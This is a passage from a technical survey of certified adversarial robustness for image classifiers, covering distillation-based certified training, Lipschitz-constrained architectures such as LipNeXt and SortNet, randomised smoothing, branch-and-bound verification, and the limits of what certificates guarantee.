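2. Attack the student and compute its features h₁, h₂, … on the attacked picture. Use IBP to find a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each of the student's features over the whole box.
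3. Shrink each interval towards the attacked value, so that it runs from (1 − α)hᵢ + αlᵢ to (1 − α)hᵢ + αuᵢ.
4. For each feature, take the squared distance from tᵢ to the farther end of the shrunken interval, and add up these distances.
5. Multiply the sum by 5 and divide it by the number of features, then add the result to the CC-IBP loss.

Suppose the teacher's value for a feature is 0.5, the student's attacked value is 0.4, and IBP's limits are 0 and 0.9. With α = 0.1, the shrunken interval runs from 0.36 to 0.45. Its farther end is 0.14 from the teacher's value, so this feature adds 0.14² ≈ 0.02 to the sum. At α = 0, the sum is the ordinary squared distance between the two networks' features. At α = 1, it is an upper bound on the squared distance that any allowed picture can cause. CC-Dist uses the same α as CC-IBP, whose mixed margins can be computed directly from the ends of the shrunken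 intervals.

De Palma trained each network six times with and without the teacher. The table gives the mean accuracies, with CC-Dist before CC-IBP.

| Test set and radius | Standard | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59% / 79.83% | 70.62% / 69.03% | 64.43% / 63.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18% / 54.13% | 36.40% / 36.06% | 35.05% / 34.89% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86% / 41.31% | 32.30% / 30.00% | 27.61% / 26.45% |
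| ImageNet at 64×64, 1/255 | 28.62% / 26.41% | 18.35% / 16.75% | 14.12% / 13.56% |

Standard accuracy rose in all four cases. Certified accuracy rose by about half a point to just over one point in three of them, and the difference in the fourth, at 8/255, was within the variation between runs. Adding a similar teacher term to SABR and MTL-IBP gave the same pattern on CIFAR-10. It clearly raised standard accuracy at 2/255 and did not significantly change certified accuracy at 8/255.

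The student has much higher certified accuracy than its teacher. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, a complete verifier certified 1.2% for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. On TinyImageNet, it certified 17.4% for the teacher, so a verifier can sometimes certify an adversarially trained network on more than a few images.

The teacher has to be robust. With an ordinarily trained teacher, the student's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 62.52%, lower than with no teacher. A more accurate teacher, a ResNet, did not help on TinyImageNet, though De Palma trained it for only 30 epochs rather than the usual teacher's 100. Training the teacher added little time on CIFAR-10 but raised the total training time by almost 70% on TinyImageNet. Verifying the students also took longer.

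### Matching a teacher's probabilities

Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT compares the networks' output probabilities instead of their features, and it keeps the teacher apart from the bounds:

1. Compute the teacher's class probabilities p on the unchanged picture.
2. Attack the student and compute its class probabilities q on the attacked picture.
3. Measure how far q is from p using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the classes, which is zero only when q equals p.
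4. Compute the ordinary IBP loss for the student over the full box, using the true label.
5. Minimise (1 − α) × divergence + α × IBP loss.

This is MTL-IBP with a different attack term. Melis and colleagues show that the new term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. For each class, the derivative with respect to the student's logit is qᵢ − pᵢ, so learning on the attacked picture stops once the student's probabilities for it match the teacher's for the clean picture.

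Ordinary adversarial training has no such stopping point, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the true class's margins grow. With AD-CERT, a teacher that gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 sets a target margin of log 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother, but they didn't measure smoothness directly. The IBP term still decreases as margins grow, but its weight α is only 0.01 at 2/255. It is also the only term that contains the true label, so the student learns the classes mainly from the teacher.

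The student has to be trained on attacked images during distillation. Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term and trained a student to match a teacher's probabilities on unchanged CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 was 30.72%, compared with 72.41% for the teacher. Training the student to match those probabilities on attacked images raised its accuracy to 73.62%.

### Which kind of distillation works better?

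To compare the methods directly, Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist in the same software, with the same teachers, settings and verifier. The next table compares their results with De Palma's results for CC-Dist, from single runs. Each cell lists standard accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Test set and radius | AD-CERT | CC-Dist, run by Melis and colleagues | CC-Dist, run by De Palma |
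|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 65.20% | 81.04% / 59.80% | 81.55% / 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49% / 35.60% | 54.32% / 34.55% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38% / 27.68% | 43.79% / 23.57% | 43.78% / 27.88% |

AD-CERT certifies 5.4 points more of the CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 in the controlled comparison, but only 0.6 points more than De Palma's own figure. On TinyImageNet, it is 0.2 points below De Palma's figure. (AD-CERT reached 28.19% there after further tuning.) De Palma's six runs at 2/255 varied far too little to explain the gap of nearly five points between the two CIFAR-10 leads, so something in the set-up must have caused it.

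At 2/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 69.97% for Melis and colleagues' CC-Dist network and 70.71% for De Palma's. This suggests that the two networks resist attacks about equally well and differ almost entirely in how much a verifier could prove.

Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the gap. They note that the weight α and the penalty on large weights match De Palma's, so the main difference is the teacher. De Palma tried several teachers and kept the one that produced the best student.

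The effect of the teacher was tested only at 8/255. Replacing a PGD teacher trained for 240 epochs with one trained for 30 raised CC-Dist's certified accuracy from 33.75% to 34.81%, and AD-CERT's from 35.21% to 35.61%. The choice of teacher therefore matters more for CC-Dist, but a one-point effect at 8/255 does not explain the five-point difference at 2/255. De Palma also takes batch normalisation statistics from the attacked images, while Melis and colleagues used Mao and colleagues' library, which takes them from the unchanged images. The two groups used different verifiers and time limits as well. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

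The fairest available comparison may be between the results that each method's own designers obtained. At 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.08% certified and 79.21% standard accuracy in its main evaluation, while CC-Dist reached 64.60% and 81.55%. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is thus about half a point higher, but its standard accuracy is more than two points lower. Even the half point is uncertain, because De Palma chose settings by their results on the test images, as is common in this field. At 8/255 the evidence for AD-CERT is somewhat stronger. Its certified accuracy averaged 35.78% over three runs, while CC-Dist averaged 34.68% in Melis and colleagues' runs and 35.05% in De Palma's.

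De Palma had also tried distilling logits, which gave 63.65% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 64.60% for distilling features. This doesn't contradict AD-CERT's results, because the two losses differ. De Palma's version kept the full CC-IBP loss and compared the teacher's logits with the student's mixed margins, which already contained interval bounds. AD-CERT compares the teacher only with the student's output on a real image.

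### Does a loss need to be expressive?

AD-CERT is not expressive under De Palma and colleagues' definition. If the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and the student matches the teacher exactly on the attacked picture, the divergence is zero, while the ordinary attack loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. At α = 0, AD-CERT's loss is therefore below the attack loss, which the definition rules out. Since AD-CERT is at least competitive with the best expressive losses, a loss need not meet the strict definition to give good results.

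The evidence better fits a looser version of the idea, in which these methods share an adjustable weight with something like adversarial training at one end and full IBP training at the other. When Melis and colleagues lowered α on TinyImageNet from 0.05 to 0.0005, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The expressive losses behave the same way.

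IBP-R, an older method, adds a penalty on unstable ReLUs to adversarial training, but no setting of the penalty turns it into IBP training. De Palma's version of IBP-R with a teacher certified 27.02% of the TinyImageNet images, close to CC-Dist's 27.61%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the best α is large, the best published figure for IBP-R is 27.55%, compared with about 35% for the expressive losses. This gap may arise because IBP-R cannot become IBP training, but the evidence is suggestive at best, since IBP-R differs from the expressive losses in other ways too.

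### Certified losses without a certificate

Bounds can also help someone who only wants a network that resists attacks. Adversarial training with many attack steps is slow, so researchers often use a single step of size ε, known as FGSM. Training this way can suddenly lead to catastrophic overfitting, where the network still resists the one-step attack but its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero.

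De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, added bounds to FGSM training of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Without the bounds, the network collapsed about halfway through its 30 epochs at 8/255, and by the third epoch at 24/255. MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP both prevented the collapse at both radii. So did a cheaper penalty called ForwAbs, which pushes the widths of the intervals through the absolute values of the weights and ignores the ReLUs:

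width after layer 1 = 2ε|W₁|1, width after layer k = |Wₖ| × (width after layer k − 1),

where 1 is a list of ones. The penalty is the sum of the final widths, and computing it takes a single pass through the network, while IBP takes two.

Exp-IBP's tolerance of enormous bounds helped in this deep network, whose intervals explode at the start of training. When De Palma and colleagues tuned the losses for certification at 8/255, IBP could certify almost 20% of the validation images for the network trained with Exp-IBP and practically none for the one trained with MTL-IBP. But tightening the intervals this far lowered accuracy under attack, so α has to be chosen specifically for empirical robustness if that is the goal.

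At a perturbation radius of 24/255, training that combined certified losses with a noisier one-step attack was more robust to AutoAttack than adversarial training with five PGD steps, and each epoch took less time. De Palma and colleagues also report that plain IBP outperformed ten-step PGD training at large radii on CIFAR-10 when the networks were shallower and trained for longer.

Such comparisons depend heavily on how well the adversarial training was done. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark at 8/255, the SABR network had 36.11% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the PGD-trained network's 35.93%. But Melis and colleagues' PGD teacher, which had the same architecture and was trained for only 30 epochs, reached 42.55%.

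## Can the guarantee be built into the layers instead?

IBP and linear relaxations start from ordinary layers and calculate how far the outputs can move. The alternative is to use only layers that never move two inputs further apart. A small change to the picture then stays small all the way to the logits, so the prediction can be certified using only the margins on the unchanged picture.

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a network whose layers all have constants of at most 1 also has a constant of at most 1, which makes it 1-Lipschitz. Most of this work uses the ℓ2 threat model, in which the radius ε limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

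### From a margin to a radius

If a picture changes by a length of at most ε, the logits of a 1-Lipschitz network also change by a length of at most ε. The most damaging change lowers the true class's logit by some amount a and raises another class's logit by the same amount. Its length is √(a² + a²) = √2 · a, so a is at most ε/√2, and the margin falls by at most 2a = √2 · ε. The prediction is therefore safe if

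every margin > √2 · ε.

For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius is the smallest margin divided by √2 · L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) gives the general rule for other norms.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives a picture of a cat the logits 1.3 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck". The smallest margin is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354, or about 90/255. The usual ℓ2 test radii for CIFAR-10 include 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, and the guarantee holds for this picture at the first two.

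Computing the certificate takes one run of the network, a subtraction and a division. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) certified the whole TinyImageNet validation set in 8 seconds on four graphics cards. A method that computes a separate Lipschitz bound around each image took 41 minutes.

A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues moved one CIFAR-10 image towards the decision boundary of an ordinary residual network, and its margin fell from 10.2 to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certified its prediction for the same image up to a distance of about 0.24.

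### Why multiplying constants is usually too pessimistic

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. A ReLU has constant 1. In the three-pixel network, the convolution can stretch a change by a factor of up to √3 and the final sum h₁ + h₂ by up to √2, so the margin's Lipschitz constant is at most √3 × √2 = √6 ≈ 2.45. With a margin of 0.45, this certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.45/√6 ≈ 0.18, while the true radius is 0.32. The certified radius is smaller because the change that the convolution stretches most raises one of its outputs and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels in the sum.

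Dividing each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value would make any network 1-Lipschitz. But Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, note that doing this after training shrinks the outputs by the product of all these singular values. Doing it during training causes a milder form of the same problem. Each layer preserves the length of vectors only in its most-stretched direction, and a vector that every layer halves is about a thousand times shorter after ten layers. Gradients shrink in the same way during backpropagation.

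An orthogonal matrix avoids both problems because all its singular values are 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. *LipSSD* (2026), which describes an object detector built from such layers, gives this as the reason for keeping all the singular values close to 1 instead of limiting only the largest.

### Orthogonal and rescaled convolutions

One way to obtain an orthogonal matrix is to take the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix A, which is a matrix that changes sign when transposed. The exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, A has the rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), and its exponential is a rotation by the angle t. Training can change t freely, and the exponential will remain orthogonal.

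A method called SOC applies this series to convolutions and cuts it off after a few terms. According to Araujo and colleagues, each layer then needs 6 to 12 convolutions in both training and testing. Another method, the Cayley transform, replaces the series with (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which requires inverting a matrix. For convolutions, it works on the Fourier transform of the image, where a convolution that wraps around at the image's edges splits into one small matrix per frequency. The convolution is orthogonal if all these small matrices are.

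Prach and Lampert's AOL ("almost-orthogonal Lipschitz") layers use a much simpler calculation. Take any weight matrix P, let M = PᵀP, and let mᵢ be the sum of the absolute values in row i of M. Because 2ab ≤ a² + b², every vector w satisfies

|Pw|² = sum of Mᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ ≤ sum of mᵢwᵢ².

Dividing column i of P by √mᵢ therefore gives a matrix that cannot lengthen any vector. For a convolution, one factor per input channel is enough, and it depends only on the kernel. For example, the inner products of the kernel (1, −1) with shifted copies of itself are −1, 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 4, so the factor is 1/√4 = ½, and the rescaled kernel (0.5, −0.5) is 1-Lipschitz on a row of pixels of any length.

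Once training ends, a program can store the rescaled weights, so prediction takes no extra time. The bound is exact when the columns of P are orthogonal. Other matrices lose some of their output range, which makes large margins harder to reach, so training moves towards orthogonal ones even without an explicit constraint. Prach and Lampert confirmed this on a trained convolution.

Araujo and colleagues showed that AOL, orthogonal layers and division by the largest singular value all follow from one condition. If T is a diagonal matrix and T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue, then two kinds of layer are 1-Lipschitz:

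W T^(−½) x + b and x − 2W T⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

The second form contains a skip connection. With a single weight vector of length 1, it leaves the points on one side of a plane in place and reflects the rest onto that side. Like folding a sheet of paper, this never moves two points further apart. SLL layers use this form and choose T much as AOL does, but with additional trainable scale factors that make the bound less conservative.

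### What the constraint restricts

A 1-Lipschitz network can't enlarge its margins by scaling up its logits, as an ordinary network can, so it has to move its decision boundaries away from the training images. Prach and Lampert encourage this by subtracting an offset from the true class's logit before applying cross-entropy. An offset of √2 sets a target certified radius of 1. The table shows the results for their smallest CIFAR-10 network as they raised both the offset and a temperature that divides the logits.

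| Offset | Standard accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2/16 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| √2/4 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| √2 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4√2 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16√2 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

The person training the network therefore has to choose which radius to prioritise. The largest offset gives worse results than the second largest in every column, so widening the margin eventually stops helping.

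The constraint also limits the choice of layers. A plain stack of norm-limited linear layers and ReLUs can't represent the absolute value function without losing gradient, because a ReLU discards everything below zero. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts neuron outputs in pairs and keeps all of them. Brau and colleagues report that skip connections like those in SLL also remove the limitation, at least for functions with a single output.

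Attention, the central operation of Transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies functions of the input by each other. Brau and colleagues know of no Transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Even among convolutions, *Orthogonium* (2025), which presents a software library of layers with built-in guarantees, notes that many recent designs support only the plain 3×3 kind, not the strided, grouped and dilated versions that modern networks use.

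### LipNeXt

Until recently, 1-Lipschitz networks gained little from additional size. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, attribute this to the computation needed to construct orthogonal matrices from free parameters. They instead update each orthogonal matrix directly, multiplying it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix, which keeps it orthogonal. Large networks train with small steps, so the first three to five terms of the exponential's power series are usually accurate enough. Once per epoch, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

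LipNeXt has no learned convolution kernels. After adding a learned code for each pixel's position, each block works as follows:

1. Multiply the channel values at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R.
2. Shift a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, wrapping around at the edges.
3. Multiply by the transpose of R and then by a second orthogonal matrix, and add a constant to each channel.
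4. Replace three quarters of the channels by their absolute values.

The shifts take the place of convolutions, since stacking them spreads information across the image. Hu and colleagues prove that a wrap-around convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, with or without a change of sign. Removing the shifts lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

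The next table gives their CIFAR-10 comparison. BRONet is a 2025 network with orthogonal convolutions, and "generated" means that training also used images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Standard | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
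| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt did worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. On CIFAR-100, the 256-million-parameter network reached 57.4% standard accuracy and certified accuracies of 44.1%, 31.9% and 22.2% at the same three radii. On TinyImageNet, it reached 45.5% standard accuracy and certified accuracies of 35.0%, 25.9% and 18.0%.

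Hu and colleagues trained a separate network on ImageNet for each radius. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. LiResNet is an earlier 1-Lipschitz design.

| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet, generated | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
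| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The eight-point gain at radius 1 comes from comparing a network of 2 billion parameters with one of 51 million, so it combines the effects of size and design. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point above that of the much smaller BRONet trained with generated images, though LipNeXt was trained without them in this comparison.

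The design clearly made large networks quick to train. The billion-parameter network took 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 graphics cards, while BRONet took 10.5 minutes with less than a tenth of the parameters. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that needs little beyond matrix multiplications and shifts, which run reliably in 16-bit arithmetic. LiResNet's numbers sometimes overflowed at that precision, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt fourfold raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers.

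### Why these figures can't be compared with the ℓ∞ ones

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 can't be compared directly with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, because the two allow very different sets of changes. Within the ℓ2 radius, an attacker could change a single colour value by 36 steps, or change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by only 0.65 of a step each.

Neither the ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 nor the ℓ∞ box of radius 2/255 contains the other. To cover the whole box, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of √3072 × 2/255 ≈ 0.43, or about 111/255. For the box of radius 8/255 it needs 1.74. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255. LipNeXt's 81.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is therefore no evidence that it is more robust than a CNN7 with 65% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

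### Distances and sorting for the ℓ∞ threat model

Under ℓ∞, a linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute weights of each neuron add up to at most 1. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove that stacking such layers with ordinary activation functions limits the certified radius, even on simple tasks. Suppose a network must detect whether at least one of d black-or-white pixels is on. With equal weights of 1/d, turning on one pixel raises the sum by only 1/d, so the certified radius is at most 1/(2d). If the network takes the largest pixel value instead, turning on one pixel raises the output by 1, and the radius is ½. They show that adding more standard layers cannot raise the radius above 1/(2d) on this kind of task, so the network needs an operation like the maximum.

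*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) introduced a neuron with such an operation built in. Instead of a weighted sum, it computes the largest difference between its inputs and its weights:

y = max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

If each input moves by at most ε, so does y, whatever the weights are. The same holds through any number of layers, so each logit moves by at most ε and each margin by at most 2ε. The picture is therefore safe if every margin exceeds 2ε.

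SortNet, from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, generalises the distance neuron. Each of its neurons adds a constant to each input, applies an activation function such as the absolute value, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and takes a weighted sum, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Sorting preserves the bound because the k-th largest value can't change by more than ε if none of the values does. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives the distance neuron.

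Sorting at every neuron would make training slow, so SortNet gives the values, from largest to smallest, the weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, which let it estimate the weighted sum without sorting. During training, it drops each value with probability ρ and takes the largest that remains. The largest value survives with probability 1 − ρ, and the second largest becomes the maximum with probability (1 − ρ)ρ, so the average of these maximums equals the weighted sum.

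On MNIST at ε = 0.3, SortNet certified 93.40% of the test images, while a network using MaxMin certified 2.0%. This is consistent with another theorem by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, which says that MaxMin networks must be very deep to represent such functions under ℓ∞. SortNet compares best with bound-trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where it certified 40.39% of the test images and Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT certified 35.78%.

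A likely reason for this lead is that SortNet's bound doesn't loosen as the radius grows, whereas a ReLU network has to give up accuracy to keep its bounds tight. SortNet is also fully connected, which probably hurts its accuracy more at small radii, where a CNN7 can stay much more accurate. On 64×64 ImageNet at 1/255, SortNet's 9.54% certified accuracy was a record in 2022, but De Palma's CC-Dist has since reached 14.12%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues name a convolutional SortNet as an open direction.

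### Certifying an average over noise

Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier and leaves the network's own outputs unbounded. This classifier returns the class that the network predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to the picture. If that class has probability p above ½ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The method works with any network, however large, but a program can only estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. According to Hu and colleagues, this sampling takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per picture. More noise improves results at large radii but worsens them at small ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev,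 2025) eases this conflict by choosing the noise level separately for each picture, which takes about 60% more computation. Smoothing is much weaker under ℓ∞, where the radius it can usefully certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for pictures with d values.

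## What exactly is guaranteed once training is over?

The guarantee comes from a verifier, which checks the finished network on one image at a time. Training on bounds, or on a mixture of bounds and attacks, guarantees nothing about new images.

### Cheap bounds first, then a search

A verifier can settle many images quickly, either by finding an adversarial example with an attack or by proving that none exists with a fast bound such as IBP or CROWN. For the rest, complete verifiers use branch and bound. They split the problem into two cases, one where a chosen unstable ReLU is active and one where it is inactive, and compute new bounds for each. They keep splitting until they have proved every case or found a counterexample.

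For example, give the three-pixel network a new last layer, so that its margin is 1.02 − h₁ − h₂. On the unchanged picture the margin is 0.42. At ε = 0.2, the two ReLU inputs, t₁ = x₁ − x₂ and t₂ = x₂ − x₃, each lie between −0.1 and 0.7. The true minimum margin is 0.02, so the picture is robust. A verifier can prove this as follows:

1. Bound the whole box. Both ReLU outputs reduce the margin, so the linear relaxation uses the top side of each triangle, s ≤ 0.875(t + 0.1). The lower bound is 1.02 − 1.05 = −0.03, which proves nothing. Adjusting the slopes α cannot help, because they affect only the lower lines.
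2. Split on t₁. Where t₁ is negative, h₁ is exactly 0 and h₂ is at most 0.7, so the margin is at least 0.32. This case is proved.
3. Where t₁ is zero or positive, h₁ equals t₁ exactly, but the lower bound is still −0.03. The slack now comes from the second ReLU. At the picture (0.9, 0.2, −0.1), its input is 0.3, but the top line allows an output of 0.35.
4. Split this case on t₂. Where t₂ is negative, the margin is at least 0.32. Where it is zero or positive, the margin is 1.02 − (x₁ − x₃), which is at least 0.02.

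The three remaining cases cover the whole box, so the picture is certified. *Fast and Complete* (2020) points out that such a proof is sound if each case's bound is sound, but that this does not guarantee completeness.

The network's original margin, h₁ + h₂ − 0.15, shows why. Suppose the verifier reaches the case where t₁ and t₂ are both negative. Both ReLUs then output 0, so the margin appears to be −0.15. But no allowed picture falls in this case, because t₁ + t₂ equals x₁ − x₃, which is at least 0.2. A verifier that ignores the conditions it split on can never rule this case out, even with no ReLUs left to split.

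Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this by adding the conditions to the linear bound, each multiplied by a weight β that is zero or positive. Since t₁ and t₂ are negative in this case, adding β(t₁ + t₂) can only lower the margin:

margin ≥ −0.15 + β(t₁ + t₂) ≥ −0.15 + 0.2β.

With β = 1 the bound is 0.05, which proves this case. Every allowed β gives a sound bound, so a program can search for good values by gradient ascent, as it does for the slopes α. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines the two searches and runs on graphics cards. Wang and colleagues report that their method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver.

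*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduces MN-BaB, which adds constraints on several neurons jointly. Bounding each case takes longer, but the tighter bounds leave fewer cases to split. MN-BaB also runs the network on the picture that minimises its linear bound. If a margin is negative for that picture, it is a counterexample and the search ends.

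Every split can double the number of cases, and in a network with thousands of unstable ReLUs, a single split may barely change the bound. Verifiers therefore estimate which split will tighten the bound most, and MN-BaB also considers how long each split will take to compute. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that the resulting search trees are still massive in practice.

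Under Kaulen and colleagues' definition of certified accuracy, an image counts as not certified if the verifier runs out of time, just as it does if it has a known adversarial example. A longer time limit or a faster computer can therefore raise a network's certified accuracy without changing the network. Stopping early is still safe, because the lowest bound among the current cases is a sound bound on the margin.

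### What a certificate covers

A certificate proves that one network predicts the same class everywhere in the box of radius ε around one picture. It also covers every smaller radius, but no larger one.

Wong and Kolter searched for the largest radius at which they could certify each MNIST test digit. For correctly classified digits, that radius was around 0.007 for an ordinarily trained network and about 0.1 for one trained on bounds at ε = 0.1.

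Certified accuracy is an average over test images whose labels are known. If a network is certified on 65% of 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about 0.9 percentage points either way, provided future images come from the same source.

A new image has no label, so its certificate proves only that the prediction is constant nearby, and that prediction may be wrong. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that, for a fully connected CIFAR-10 network and a small ℓ2 radius, the certifier approved 46.12% of the test images. Only 35.95% were both certified and correctly classified, so more than a fifth of the certified predictions were wrong. Still, 78% of certified predictions were correct, compared with 58% of predictions for all test images.

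### Using certificates to detect attacks

Wong and Kolter also use certificates to screen incoming images. Their detector flags an image if it cannot certify the class the network predicts.

Suppose an attacker changes a correctly classified image by at most ε and makes the prediction wrong. The original lies within ε of the altered image, so the box around the altered image contains two images with different predictions. No sound verifier can certify that box, so the detector flags every such attack. It can miss attacks that use larger changes and attacks on images that the network already got wrong.

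The detector's drawback is that it can raise false alarms. With Mao and colleagues' IBP-trained network for MNIST at ε = 0.1, it would flag at most 1.75% of unchanged test digits. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the best CNN7 networks have a certified accuracy of about 35%, it could flag almost two thirds of unchanged images.

An attacker can also cause false alarms. If the original image has a certificate at ε, the attack cannot change its predicted class. But the box around the attacked image reaches up to 2ε from the original, where the prediction may differ. If it does, the detector flags an image that the network classifies correctly. Preventing these alarms requires robustness at 2ε.

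### Changes outside the box

Wong and Kolter acknowledge that many attacks do not fit within a small ℓ∞ box. They cite specially made glasses that fooled face-recognition software, and simple rotations and translations that fooled convolutional networks.

Moving a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel changes some pixel values by 1, ten times the MNIST radius of 0.1. Brightening a whole image by 10/255 takes it outside the CIFAR-10 box of 8/255, although a person would barely notice.

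Wong and Kolter's bound is easy to adapt to other norms. For the ℓ2 threat model, the term ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …), where the g's are the coefficients on the pixels, becomes ε√(g₁² + g₂² + …). With its original margin and CROWN's slopes, the three-pixel network has coefficients (1, 0, −1), so the picture is certified up to an ℓ2 radius of 0.45/√2 ≈ 0.32. A defender can train for several norms by adding up a loss for each, but this takes more computation, and each added norm restricts the network further.

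Bounds can also cover geometric changes if a program can enclose all the resulting pictures in a box. Suppose the three-pixel picture (0.7, 0.4, 0.1) may shift right by any fraction of a pixel, with its first value repeated at the edge. A full shift gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.4), which changes two pixels by 0.3 and so exceeds the ℓ∞ guarantee's limit of 0.225. But every shift up to one pixel lies in the box where x₁ = 0.7, 0.4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.7 and 0.1 ≤ x₃ ≤ 0.4. Neither ReLU input is negative in this box, so the margin is x₁ − x₃ − 0.15, which is at least 0.15. A linear bound therefore certifies all these shifts, while IBP fails because its lower bound on the margin is −0.15.

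The box also contains many pictures that no shift can produce, and for a real photograph it would be wide wherever the picture has an edge. A program can narrow the box by dividing the range of shifts or angles into short pieces and bounding each separately. This works for changes described by a few numbers, such as an angle or the strength of a blur. Snow, fog and stickers are much harder to describe as a set of pictures, and a certificate for small pixel changes gives no guarantee against them.

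### When the data change

A new camera or a new kind of scene can lower both standard and certified accuracy, because the test images no longer represent what the network receives. Individual certificates remain valid, since the verifier computes each one from the image itself, regardless of its source. Wong and Kolter's detector therefore still flags every attack within its radius, but it may raise more false alarms.

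### Rounding errors

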